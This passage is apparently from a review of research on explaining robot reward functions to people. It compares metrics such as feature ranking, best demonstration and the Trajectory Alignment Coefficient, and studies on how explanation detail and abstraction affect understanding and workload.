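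The new formula's weakness is that the score depends on how bad the worst route is, so a task with one disastrous option can make almost everyone look competent. If the arm could also throw the cup at the wall for a reward of −40, A's score would rise to 1 − 2.1/35 = 0.94, even though the person who chose A understands the robot no better.

The original proposal also adds the two feature test scores into one total, the two behaviour test scores into another, and all four into a grand total in which each counts equally. Someone who scores 2 out of 4 overall could therefore know every weight but be unable to predict the robot's behaviour at all, or predict it perfectly but be unable to name a single feature.

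### Ranking the features

For their experiments, Sanneman and colleagues chose a simpler feature test called *feature ranking*. People put a fixed list of features in order of importance, and the score uses only the pairwise comparisons that follow from that order:

FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

W_GT contains the comparisons in the real reward function (the "ground truth"). Suppose the true order is person > laptop > tilt and someone answers person > tilt > laptop. Both orders imply person > laptop and person > tilt, but the true order implies laptop > tilt while the answer implies tilt > laptop. The denominator counts all four comparisons and the numerator counts the two that are shared, so the answer scores 2/4, or 0.5.

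That is a low score for swapping two neighbours, and the penalty depends on the length of the list. With six features there are 15 pairs, and the same mistake leaves 14 shared comparisons out of 16 distinct ones, for a score of 0.88. Random answers also score fairly high on short lists, averaging 0.4 over the six possible orders of three features. A feature-ranking score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many features people had to rank.

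The order also doesn't show how much the weights differ. Weights of 8, 6 and 5 produce the same ranking as weights of 8, 0.2 and 0.1, although in the second case the robot would nearly ignore everything except the person. Because people rank by importance, the test can't detect a wrong sign either, so someone who mistakenly thinks the robot is attracted to laptops can get full marks.

### Knowing the weights and knowing the behaviour

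Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined whether such tests measure one kind of understanding or several. They proposed four metrics, tried them in an experiment with people, and used factor analysis to find which scores rose and fell together. When two scores do, a single underlying factor may account for both.

Sanneman identifies two metrics. *Feature alignment* is the similarity between a person's features and weights and the robot's, and *policy alignment* is the similarity between the behaviour that follows from each. Both can measure how well a robot has understood a person after learning from them, or how well a person has understood a robot after an explanation. These definitions are more specific than those in much of the field, where definitions of value alignment are diverse and often shallow, according to *Understanding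 the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, 2025).

The factor analysis result is a good reason to report two scores instead of one total, but it is weaker evidence that either score captures what matters in practice. Factor analysis shows which test scores correlate, and they can correlate because the tests have a similar format. For example, someone good with lists and rankings may do well on both feature tests, and someone good at reading maps may do well on both behaviour tests.

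There is also a mathematical reason to expect the split, since many different weights lead to the same behaviour, as with route B. *Value Alignment Verification* defines a robot as exactly aligned with a person if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the person's, even if the weights differ.

The word "every" rules out a reward function that gives everything the same number, because terrible policies are also optimal under it. The best demonstration measure is less strict, because people produce only one route. Someone who has learned nothing and thinks all three routes are equally good still has a one-in-three chance of choosing B and scoring 1.

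### Why one test scenario isn't enough

Researchers who study how robots learn from people face the reverse problem of scoring a robot's estimate of a person's weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, divide most of the usual measures into two classes. Parameter-based measures compare the weights directly. The best known is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Reward-based measures score the route that is best under the estimated weights by how much reward the person would give it, like the best demonstration measure with the roles swapped.

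Both kinds of measure can mislead, as an example in the paper shows. A vehicle follows smooth curves to a goal, and a user cares equally about a short path and a smooth ride, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), each have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights, so a parameter-based measure gives them the same score. On the first map, the best possible reward is −5.84. The first estimate leads to a route worth −5.92 and the second to one worth −6.36, so the first is better on this map. After the goal moves, the second estimate is better because it leads to the best route, worth −3.39, while the first leads to one worth −3.56.

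Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that unless the match is perfect, the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large however close the cosine is to 1. They also proved that a near-perfect result in one scenario guarantees nothing about the result in another. They then measured correlations using random weights in three simulated tasks: steering a vehicle around people, driving on a road, and serving drinks with a robot arm. The average correlation between the cosine and the reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. Between rewards in different scenarios of the same task, it was 0.44 for steering, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Because the weights were random rather than learned, these figures don't show how large a real learner's errors would be, but they do show that a good score on one measure is poor evidence of a good score on the other.

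The same arithmetic applies to a person learning about a robot. Someone who has swapped the two largest weights thinks that the coffee robot penalises closeness to the laptop by 8 and closeness to the person by 6. They expect rewards of −4.8 for route B, −7.1 for C and −8.5 for A, so they choose B, which is correct, and get a perfect score for best demonstration. When the vase blocks B, they choose C but the robot chooses A, so they score 0.

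Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest, as one remedy, testing in several scenarios, perhaps choosing those where errors would do the most damage. For a study of explanations, that means having people draw routes on more than one table, including at least one where the robot has to give up something its reward function favors.

### Scoring a whole ranking

Best demonstration uses only a person's first choice. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* takes in the rest of their ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed it to help engineers check whether a reward function matches what an expert wants. The expert compares pairs of trajectories, and the software ranks the same pairs by their total reward. The coefficient is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

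σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the expert. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

The paper's example is a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options (a safe trip, the risky policy, staying parked and a crash) form six pairs, and the reward function orders five of them as most people would. The coefficient is therefore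 (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, even though the one disagreement could lead to someone's death.

The coefficient doesn't require writing down the true reward function, and it doesn't change if an engineer doubles all the rewards. A fairly short list of trajectories may be enough, since in a small grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated closely with those from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that differ a lot in behaviour, because a set that covers only one kind of situation can miss errors in other situations.

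Researchers could also use the coefficient in reverse, to measure how well people understand the robot's reward. After an explanation, a participant would rank a dozen clips by how much reward they think each one earns, and researchers would compare that ranking with the robot's. Participants wouldn't need to draw or steer anything, and 12 clips would yield 66 pairwise comparisons. When there are no ties, the coefficient equals twice the preference-elicitation score minus 1, so a guesser averages 0 instead of 0.5.

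The table shows how the person with the swapped weights would do on each measure.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Feature ranking of person, laptop and tilt | 0.50 |
| Preference elicitation on the three pairs of routes | 0.67 |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on the same pairs | 0.33 |
| Best demonstration with all three routes open | 1.00 |
| Best demonstration with route B blocked | 0.00 |

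The same misunderstanding can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the test. Two studies that use different tests may therefore reach different conclusions about an explanation even if their participants understood it equally well.

Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to separate a very good reward function from a moderately good one. They instead generate a series of policies that improves step by step from a poor one to an expert's, then check whether the reward function ranks the whole series correctly. A test for people could similarly include clips that are close in quality. However, the coefficient would still treat all mistakes alike, so mixing up routes B and C, which differ by 3.5, would lower it as much as mixing up A and C, which differ by 1.4.

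### Measuring the effort

The usual measure of mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Right after a task, people rate its mental demand, its physical demand, the time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they had to work and how frustrated they felt. Many researchers take a simple average of the six ratings. Some also change the scale or add questions, so a workload score of 3 in one study may not be comparable to a 3 in another.

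Self-report is easy to collect and works in an online survey, but it misses a lot. People rate the task as a whole, so their ratings may not show a moment of overload. They also use rating scales differently, which Sanneman and colleagues allowed for by giving each participant a separate baseline in part of their statistical analysis. Their participants answered the workload questions once per scenario, alongside the two tests of understanding, so the ratings may reflect the effort of taking the tests as well as reading the explanation.

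A low workload rating can also mean that a participant gave up. Someone who stops reading a table of weights after the second line has done little work and may accurately report that. The performance question adds to the problem, because a participant who has confidently misread the explanation will report doing well, which lowers their workload score. Workload ratings are therefore hard to interpret without an understanding score from the same participants.

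Researchers can measure workload without relying on people's own judgement of it by giving participants a *secondary task*. The participant studies the explanation while doing something else, such as watching a second robot cross rocky ground. A drop in performance on the secondary task suggests that studying the explanation is using up mental capacity. If people have separate pools of capacity for what they see and what they hear, listening for a tone may be a poor measure of the load of reading a table. The secondary task also adds work, which changes the situation researchers want to measure.

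Physiological measures such as heart rate, skin properties and eye movements can track a person's state during the task instead of afterwards. Sanneman and colleagues note that these measures tend to be more invasive and are difficult to use outside a laboratory. A raised heart rate is also ambiguous, since it may come from worry about the test.

### When a score lowers the workload

Two studies of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measured both workload and success. In the first, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. The task was set in a small grid world, where a simulated creature had to avoid hunger but couldn't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose which of two reward functions matched it better. Each participant did this under three conditions: with the reward functions alone,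 with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a chart comparing the rankings.

When shown only the reward functions, participants chose the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% with the chart. Average workload, measured on a modified NASA-TLX with a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart.

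The first condition is more informative about reward explanation than the others. Its participants knew the field and saw the complete reward function, but often couldn't tell what behaviour it would produce. One complained that it is very hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The improvement in the other conditions is weaker evidence of understanding, because participants could pick the function with the higher coefficient without thinking about either function. Following the coefficient was also bound to be a good strategy, since the "expert" ranking came from the same measure that later decided which policy was better.

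In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees tuned the eight weights of a moon-landing game to match an expert's preferences in 15 pairs of clips. After every change, all of them saw each clip's total reward, and six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Programs trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that didn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

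Overall workload was about 30% lower with the coefficient. The other group could in principle have calculated the same number from the rewards on their screens, so the coefficient only saved participants some arithmetic. It didn't save them many steps, as they changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Part of the drop may come from the questionnaire itself, since participants with the coefficient rated themselves as more successful and could see on the screen how well they were doing.

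## Experiments that compare the full reward function with simpler explanations

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah tested whether people still understand a robot after reading a shorter explanation of its reward function. They compared many explanation techniques on reward functions of different lengths. The experiments focus on *reward complexity*, the number of features in the reward function, which is one of four axes of domain complexity named in their 2021 proposal.

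*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) describes part of Sanneman and Shah's set-up. They used two domains, a grid world and a task with waypoints. One explanation showed the weights as a bar graph, and another was a HIGHLIGHTS summary of the robot's behaviour. They measured understanding with open questions, feature sub-selection, preference elicitation and predictions of what the robot would do.

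Longer reward functions were associated with higher workload and poorer understanding. Showing people the reward function directly worked well at every length, and abstractions ranked second for understanding. Full or nearly full information was also associated with higher workload. For long reward functions, abstractions were associated with lower workload and more favourable ratings.

The published abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, the number of participants, or the number of features in each condition. A designer needs the sizes to decide whether the full list is worth the extra effort. If abstractions worked almost as well as the full list, they would be the obvious choice for a long reward function, but if they worked much worse, an inspector who has an hour should still get the full list.

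The workload result is also a reason not to trim the explanation only slightly. If nearly full information is about as tiring as full information, cutting one feature out of eight saves the reader little effort.

### What the tests reward

Part of the drop in understanding may come from the scoring. Under the feature score in the 2021 proposal, a reward function with three features has six items to get right, and one with six features has 21. Someone who remembers only the two largest weights and which of them is larger knows three items, and so scores 0.50 on the short function and 0.14 on the long one. This person does know a smaller share of the long function. But for the coffee robot with six features, those two weights were enough to put routes A, B and C in the right order, so the low score is a poor guide to how well this person would predict the robot.

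The same arithmetic may help explain why abstractions beat other simplifications. The coffee robot's three-group abstraction lists all six features, and its group weights give the right answer for 12 of the 15 comparisons between them, so a perfect reader would score 18/21, or 0.86. A perfect reader of the two-feature subset would learn only two features and one comparison and score 0.14, although the subset has just one fewer number to read. This advantage matters to someone who wants to understand the robot's reward function, but less to someone who only wants to stay out of the arm's way.

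Direct explanation has an even bigger advantage on feature tests, because participants have just seen the answers in the bar graph and need only remember them. Predicting behaviour is harder for them.

### Busier people and larger teams

An explanation that works for someone with nothing else to do may fail for someone who is busy, so Sanneman's thesis adds two more kinds of complexity. *Task complexity* is the number of tasks a person has to do at once when they receive the explanation, and *team complexity* is the number of robots or other agents that share the work.

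Across these experiments, abstractions again looked like a promising compromise between complete information and low workload, but it mattered which abstraction people got. That complicates any verdict on abstraction as a technique. There is only one complete list of weights, whereas the coffee robot's six features can form three pairs in 15 different ways, and some of them are bad. Suppose an engineer pairs closeness to the person with height, closeness to the laptop with length of the path, and tilt with jerk. With averaged weights, the formula becomes:

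R₃′ = −4.5 × (person + height) − 3.5 × (laptop + length) − 4 × (tilt + jerk)

Route A now scores −6.7, B −7.35 and C −7.4, so a reader would expect the robot to carry the coffee straight over the laptop. It actually takes route B. The earlier grouping has the same number of groups and takes about as much effort to read, but it predicts the robot's choice correctly.

Sanneman and colleagues later described the abstractions in the 2022 study as hand-crafted. The study's good result for abstractions therefore depends partly on the skill of whoever grouped the features. Abstractions made by an inexperienced engineer might work less well.

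More surprisingly, people gave better subjective ratings to scenarios with more complex teams (those with more agents), though this doesn't prove that they understood them better. Sanneman suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few robots with complicated ones. If so, simplifying a robot's job is one way to make its behaviour easier to explain. For example, an office could give the coffee to one arm and the dirty cups to another, instead of explaining how a single arm trades off the two jobs.

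### When the full list did worst

Lee tested whether direct explanation would also outperform a better method of teaching by demonstration, and found nearly the opposite. The study divided 204 online participants into three groups of 68. The first group saw the reward function's weights in a bar graph with the exact numbers. The second took a lesson with demonstrations, short tests and feedback, plus extra examples for people who made mistakes. The third received both the graph and the lesson. All participants then predicted the robot's best route in six new situations in each of two grid worlds.

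Both worlds had only three features. Abstract shapes replaced the objects so that participants could not guess that mud was bad. In the delivery world, the robot loses 3 for moving out of mud, gains 3.5 for picking up a battery and loses 1 for every action. In the skateboard world, it also loses 1 for every action, but gets back 0.825 for each move with the skateboard and 0.4875 for each move on a marked path.

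The table gives the average results. *Regret* is the reward lost by choosing a worse route than the robot would, so lower is better. Participants rated ease of use and their own understanding from 1 to 5 before they took the final tests.

| Measure | Weights only | Lesson only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, delivery | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Regret, skateboard | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Ease of use | 3.76 | 3.25 | 3.22 |
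| Felt understanding | 4.21 | 3.65 | 4.19 |

People who saw only the weights made the worst predictions, yet they felt they understood the robot better than people who took only the lesson. They also rated their explanation the easiest to use. That rating came from questions about how frustrating, confusing and taxing the learning was, so it is close to a measure of workload. In the 2022 study, full information went with more workload, but here it went with the least. The simplest reason is that three bars are quicker to read than a long lesson.

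An example with invented distances shows why the weights helped so little in the skateboard world. The direct route to the goal takes six moves, for a total penalty of 6. Another route also takes six moves, but four of them are on the path, so its penalty is 2 + 4 × 0.5125 = 4.05. A third route takes three moves to fetch the skateboard and five to ride it, for a penalty of 3 + 5 × 0.175 = 3.875, so the robot fetches the skateboard. If the skateboard were one square farther from the robot and one square closer to the goal, that penalty would be 4.70 and the robot would take the path instead. To predict the robot's choice, a reader who knows all three weights exactly still has to find the candidate routes, count their squares and notice that the best two totals differ by less than a fifth of the penalty for an ordinary move.

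Mud is easier to reason about. The penalty for crossing it is 3, so a detour is worth taking if it adds two moves but not if it adds four, whatever is happening elsewhere on the grid. Lee says the delivery world allows "local" planning, while the skateboard world requires "global" planning. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee, Admoni and Simmons had already argued that people may struggle to work out the best behaviour from a numerical reward function, especially if it has many features or includes vague ones, such as a driver's aggressiveness.

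The false confidence is the more worrying result because, as Lee warns, people who feel they understand may stop learning too early. Participants might have rated their understanding lower if they had been asked after the test, when they had tried to use the weights.

The comparison was not quite fair, though, because the group that saw only the weights went straight from an information page to the ratings and the final test, while the other groups had already practised on similar puzzles. In an earlier experiment with the same lesson, the median number of demonstrations and tests was 11 for the delivery world and 22 for the skateboard world. Some of the gap may therefore reflect practice at finding good routes on a grid, which would help with any reward function. The experiment had no group that saw the weights and practised on the same grids with a different reward function, which would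 have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of the explanation.

Adding the weights to the lesson made little difference to predictions. Average regret over both worlds was 0.22 with the weights and 0.24 without them, and the difference was not statistically significant. With the weights, though, participants felt they understood more and said that each step of the lesson improved their understanding more. One participant said that a demonstration had reinforced the importance of a shape whose value they already knew. Another said they would have moved the same way without being shown.

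### Why the results disagree

The two studies compared direct explanation with different alternatives. In the 2022 study, the alternative was a HIGHLIGHTS summary of behaviour, which doesn't adapt to the viewer. Lee's lesson used demonstrations chosen for what they revealed about the weights, and it continued until people answered correctly. Direct explanation could easily work better than the summary but worse than the lesson.

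The studies also tested different things. Lee's main test measured only predictions of behaviour. A test of features would have been trivial for the group given the weights, since they stayed on the screen throughout. The lesson seems to have been much worse at conveying the weights. In the earlier experiment, Lee asked people who had taken the lesson to guess the weights and checked only whether the signs were right. In the delivery world, 40 of 68 people got the signs right, and in the skateboard world 37 of 68 did. Many of the others had presumably learned to choose good routes while believing that the robot was penalised for something it was rewarded for, or the reverse.

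The full list is therefore still the safer choice for an inspector, who needs the signs, but the lesson would be better for someone who shares a workspace with the robot.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with explicit numbers in a small pilot, *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A person and a simulated robot cleared toy ducks and bricks off a table. They chose items at the same time, and the reward for each item depended on who picked it up. If both chose the same item, the pickup failed and the penalty for the step still applied. One group could consult a list of all the rewards as they played. The other three groups watched easy, medium or hard demonstrations.

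The group with the score sheet was the least accurate when asked to pick the team's strategy from a list, and the group with easy demonstrations played best. Each group had only three of the 12 participants, so a single confused player could have changed the ranking. The pilot is at most a hint that people can see every number and still miss the division of labour that follows from those numbers.

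The clearest evidence that a complete formula can be worse than a short one comes from outside robotics. Lee cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on a model that predicts apartment prices by adding up weighted features, much as a linear reward function does. People who saw all eight features and their weights simulated the model's predictions less accurately than people who saw a two-feature version. The researchers suspected information overload. However, the two groups were simulating different models, and a two-feature model is easier to calculate. If a robot's reward function uses eight features, showing people only two doesn't change the function they have to simulate.

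### Counting features is a crude measure of complexity

The delivery and skateboard worlds have the same number of features, so they should have been equally hard to understand if that number determined difficulty. But people who were given only the weights had about four times as much regret in the skateboard world. Part of this difference comes from how Lee scaled the weights. Their squares add up to 1 in each world, so an ordinary move lowers the reward by about 0.72 in the skateboard world and 0.21 in the delivery world. Measured in moves, this group's regret was about 1.5 per puzzle in the skateboard world and 1.2 in the delivery world.

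By the same conversion, people who took the lesson lost about 0.45 moves in the skateboard world and about 0.75 in the delivery world. The lesson's advantage over the weights is still more than twice as large in the skateboard world, at about one move compared with less than half a move in the delivery world. Lee's claim that bare weights become less adequate as a domain gets more complex therefore still holds after the conversion. The claim that the skateboard world was harder for everyone depends more on the ratings, which were clearly lower there for people who took the lesson.

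Besides the number of features, Lee suggests considering how much they interact, how close the trade-offs are and how familiar the robot's behaviour is. An experiment by Qian and Unhelkar supports considering familiarity. Their participants struggled most with a navigation robot, although its world had only 400 possible states, compared with 3,200 and 80,000 in the other two. Some of the robot's movements were unintuitive, which apparently mattered more than the size of its world.

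This makes the main result of the 2022 study harder to apply. A designer can count a robot's features in advance, but two robots with six features each may need different explanations. A list of weights may be enough for a coffee robot at a wide table, where it always has room to go around everything. At a narrow table, small differences in distance determine whether the robot crowds the person or the laptop, so the owner probably needs to see some routes as well.

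These comparisons also rely on features that people can name. Lee's methods assume a linear reward function that separates cleanly into meaningful features, and hand-made abstractions need features that somebody can sort into sensible groups. Lee expects such groups to matter more when there are more than three features, because people find it hard to reason about more than three variables at once. For a robot whose reward comes from a neural network, an engineer would first have to find a readable approximation of the reward. Errors in that approximation would add to the reader's mistakes, and the experiments do not show how large the combined error would be.

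Participants also learned each reward function from scratch, whereas someone teaching a robot sees its estimate repeatedly and may find the full list much less tiring than the 2022 study suggests. If the owner already knows the coffee robot's six weights and only the laptop weight has changed since the last round, a complete update takes one line. An abstraction could hide the same change inside the average for "crowding".

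## Experiments that vary how much an abstraction leaves out

An engineer who simplifies a reward function by hand chooses both the number of groups and their contents, so if readers misunderstand the robot, either choice could be the cause. Sanneman and colleagues had software form the groups instead, which let them vary the amount of detail and the quality of the grouping separately. The software uses the *information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), which compresses data while keeping whatever helps to predict some other quantity.

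Research on language gave some reason to think the method would suit people. Colour words in many languages come close to the best possible trade-off between a simple vocabulary and a precise one. "Crimson" describes a shade more precisely than "red" does, but a language with a separate word for every shade would be very hard to learn.

### Complexity and distortion

The abstractions in these experiments merge places or colours into groups and show one reward for each group, whereas the coffee robot's abstractions merged features, such as closeness to the person and closeness to the laptop. X stands for an item, such as a square on a grid, Y for its reward and Z for its group.

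The *complexity* of an abstraction, I(X;Z), is the number of bits that the group reveals about the item. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Reward distortion* is the average squared error of someone who knows only the group and guesses the reward as well as possible:

D(Z;Y) = (1/n) Σ (Ŷ(Z) − Y)²

Here n is the number of items, Y is an item's real reward, and Ŷ(Z) is the best guess for its group, which is the group's average reward.

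Suppose there are four equally likely squares with rewards of −1, −0.8, 0.8 and 1.

| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 0.82 |
| −1 with −0.8, and 0.8 with 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| −1 with 0.8, and −0.8 with 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Each on its own | 2 | 0 |

With a single group, the best guess is 0 for every square, and the squared errors (1, 0.64, 0.64 and 1) average 0.82. Pairing the two low rewards and the two high ones gives guesses of −0.9 and 0.9, which are each off by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. The mismatched pairs give guesses of −0.1 and 0.1, which are each off by 0.9, for a squared error of 0.81. Readers of the mismatched version therefore learn almost nothing about the rewards, even though they have as much to take in as readers of the matched version.

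Two abstractions can have the same number of groups but use different numbers of bits. On a grid of 25 squares, a two-colour map uses only 0.24 bits if it separates one square from the other 24, but almost exactly 1 bit if it splits the grid into 12 and 13 squares.

### How the software chooses the groups

The information bottleneck method looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

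I(Y;Z) is the *informativeness* of the abstraction, the number of bits that the group provides about the reward. β is the penalty on each bit of complexity, so raising it leads to fewer groups. Some papers put the weight on informativeness instead. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), for example, uses a weight that leads to more detail as it increases.

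Informativeness does not distinguish the well-matched pairing of the four squares from the mismatched one. All four rewards are different, so knowing the group gives exactly one bit about the reward in either pairing, and the formula gives both the same score, 1 − β. To score the well-matched pairing higher, the software has to treat similar rewards as at least partly the same.

Rounding is a crude way to do this. If the rewards are rounded to −1, −1, 1 and 1, the well-matched pairs still give one bit of information about them, but the mismatched pairs give none. With β at 0.5, the well-matched pairs score 0.5, the mismatched pairs score −0.5, and one group or four groups score 0. Sanneman and colleagues had a related reason for judging their finished abstractions by distortion, since informativeness doesn't measure how wrong a prediction is.

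Better software can't remove the trade-off altogether. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation with a given error must be at least about as long as the shortest description that achieves the same error. The theorem covers only the length of explanations, so experiments are needed to show how hard people find them to understand.

### Squares, colours and deliberately bad groups

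The first experiment used a 5×5 grid with a reward for each square. Participants had to find the best route between opposite corners, using nine squares and no diagonal moves. In the smooth version, called the Manhattan grid, one square was worth 1, and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, to a minimum of −1. In the random grid, each square had a random reward between −1 and 1.

The second experiment used 122 colours from the World Color Survey, a study of colour names across languages. In the smooth version, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it, from 0 to 1. In the irregular version, Sanneman and colleagues divided the same scale into eight equal bins and gave neighbouring bins very different rewards. A colour with a blue value of 0.124 was worth 0.5, while one with 0.126 was worth -0.5. For the route question, participants guided a robot across a grid of coloured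 samples and tried to collect the most valuable ones.

If every grouping had been as good as possible, the more complex ones would also have had less distortion, making the effects of complexity and distortion hard to separate. Sanneman and colleagues therefore also had the software form groups that predicted something other than the reward. It grouped grid squares by column or row, which produced strips, and colours by their amount of red. Two of the red-based groups had average blue values of 0.43 and 0.47, so participants could learn almost nothing about the smooth reward from them.

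Three ways of grouping and five levels of complexity gave 15 abstractions of each reward function, with between one and eight regions each. Each participant saw one abstraction of a smooth reward and a different one of an irregular reward, both shown as heat maps in which each shade stands for a reward. After each heat map, they ranked squares or colours by importance, picked a route and answered the six NASA-TLX questions.

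Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 completed the colour survey. Sanneman and colleagues excluded six people from the grid survey and two from the colour survey for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. That left 45 people in each experiment, or about three for each abstraction.

### What happened to understanding and workload

The table shows Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. They range from −1 to 1.

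| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth colours | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Irregular colours | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

When distortion was higher, people ranked features less accurately for every reward function and chose worse routes on both grids. All correlations without a note were significant at p < 0.001.

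The workload results are less certain. Only the random grid had a significant correlation between complexity and workload. The Manhattan grid had a correlation of 0.23, but with 45 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.49, so this result doesn't rule out an effect. The p-values for the colours appear to come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.11 and 0.24, so the evidence from each colour scenario alone is weaker than it first appears.

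Sanneman and colleagues then combined both scenarios in each experiment and fitted *mixed-effects models*, which include a separate baseline for each participant. The fitted lines were:

| Measure | Grids | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking | 0.35 − 0.92 × distortion | 0.34 − 0.70 × distortion |
| Best demonstration | 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion | 0.73 − 1.11 × distortion |
| Workload | 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity | 156.2 + 39.4 × complexity |

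All three grid trends were significant at p < 0.001. For the colours, the trends in feature ranking and workload were significant at p < 0.05, but the trend in best demonstration was not (p = 0.12).

These effects are large on the grids. An undistorted map is associated with a nearly perfect route, while a distortion of 0.2 lowers the expected score to 0.58. Two bits of complexity raise the expected workload from 80 to 147.

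The feature-ranking results are harder to interpret. Even with no distortion, the expected score is only about 0.35, roughly what a random order without ties would get on the random grid. The trend (−0.97) may also reflect the scoring as much as people's understanding of the reward. When a heat map has only one shade, the sensible answer is to rank every square equally. If ties don't count as comparisons, that answer scores zero, while a map with more shades gives people more comparisons to get right.

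Feature ranking also ignores signs, and the sample answer for the grid gave squares worth 1 and −1 the same rank.

### Why the colour maps didn't improve routes

Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found no link between distortion and best demonstration. Some participants found the best route by luck, even with an abstraction that gave them no information. The way the abstraction was drawn may also have mattered. In the grid experiment, the heat map covered the same 25 squares as the route, so people could follow the squares with the best shades. In the colour experiment, the heat map covered a separate chart of colours. Participants had to find each sample's colour on the chart, read off its reward, remember it and then plan a route.

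The fitted lines are better explained by the drawing than by lucky guesses. Lucky guesses would raise scores for people with bad explanations, but they wouldn't explain why people with good explanations did poorly. With no distortion, the expected score was 0.73 for the colours and 1.02 for the grids. Exact lucky guesses should also be rare. A 5×5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, so if only one was best, a blind guess would find it about once in 70 tries.

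A trend may also have been harder to detect for the smooth colours because their distortion covered a narrower range, up to only about 0.1, compared with about 0.25 for the random grid.

The workload results agree with the route results. Expected workload was 156 for a colour map with no information and 147 for a grid map with two bits. This comparison is rough because different people took the two surveys, but it suggests that an awkward task or display can add more effort than a lot of extra detail does. A direct test would use the same colours and rewards twice, once with the values on a separate chart and once with the values on the samples themselves.

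The failed colour test is arguably the more realistic one, because an owner who reads the coffee robot's weights on a screen also has to connect them to a table somewhere else.

### How far the correlations go

Because the researchers controlled which abstractions people saw, these results are better evidence of cause and effect than correlations from everyday use would be. However, the fitted models predict understanding from distortion alone and workload from complexity alone. The mismatched groups could also be used to test whether a more complex map confuses people more at equal distortion, or whether a misleading map is more tiring than an accurate one, but this would require a model with both variables.

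Complexity also doesn't depend on where the rewards are. If someone shuffled the Manhattan grid's rewards among its squares, the best abstractions would have the same number of bits and the same distortion. But the groups form orderly bands around one square on the original grid, and they would be scattered on the shuffled one. People would probably find the bands easier to read.

Sanneman and colleagues also suggest that smooth reward functions may suit abstraction better than irregular ones. In both experiments, feature ranking tracked distortion more closely for the smooth rewards. But the Manhattan grid also has only seven different rewards, so seven groups and 2.5 bits are enough to show it without error. The random grid has 25 different rewards and needs 4.6 bits. Feature ranking may track distortion less closely there because there are more values to convey, rather than because of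 how they are arranged. For the colours, the gap between −0.47 and −0.40 is too small to show whether smoothness helps.

Sanneman and colleagues propose that designers could use their findings to set the level of detail. A designer would choose the highest acceptable workload, find the matching complexity, and then pick the abstraction with the least distortion at that complexity. A workload limit of 130 would allow 1.5 bits of complexity according to the line for the grids, but it would rule out every abstraction according to the line for the colours, where the expected workload starts at 156. The designer would therefore have to run a new experiment for each kind of task and display.

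They also acknowledge that the relationship may not be linear. Below some level of detail, an explanation may become harder to use because the reader has to fill in what is missing. In that case, the explanation with the fewest bits would not be the easiest to use.

Distortion limits don't transfer easily between robots either. Doubling all of a robot's rewards quadruples the distortion but doesn't change its behaviour, so a limit of 0.1 could be strict for one robot and lax for another.

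### From 25 squares to a robot arm

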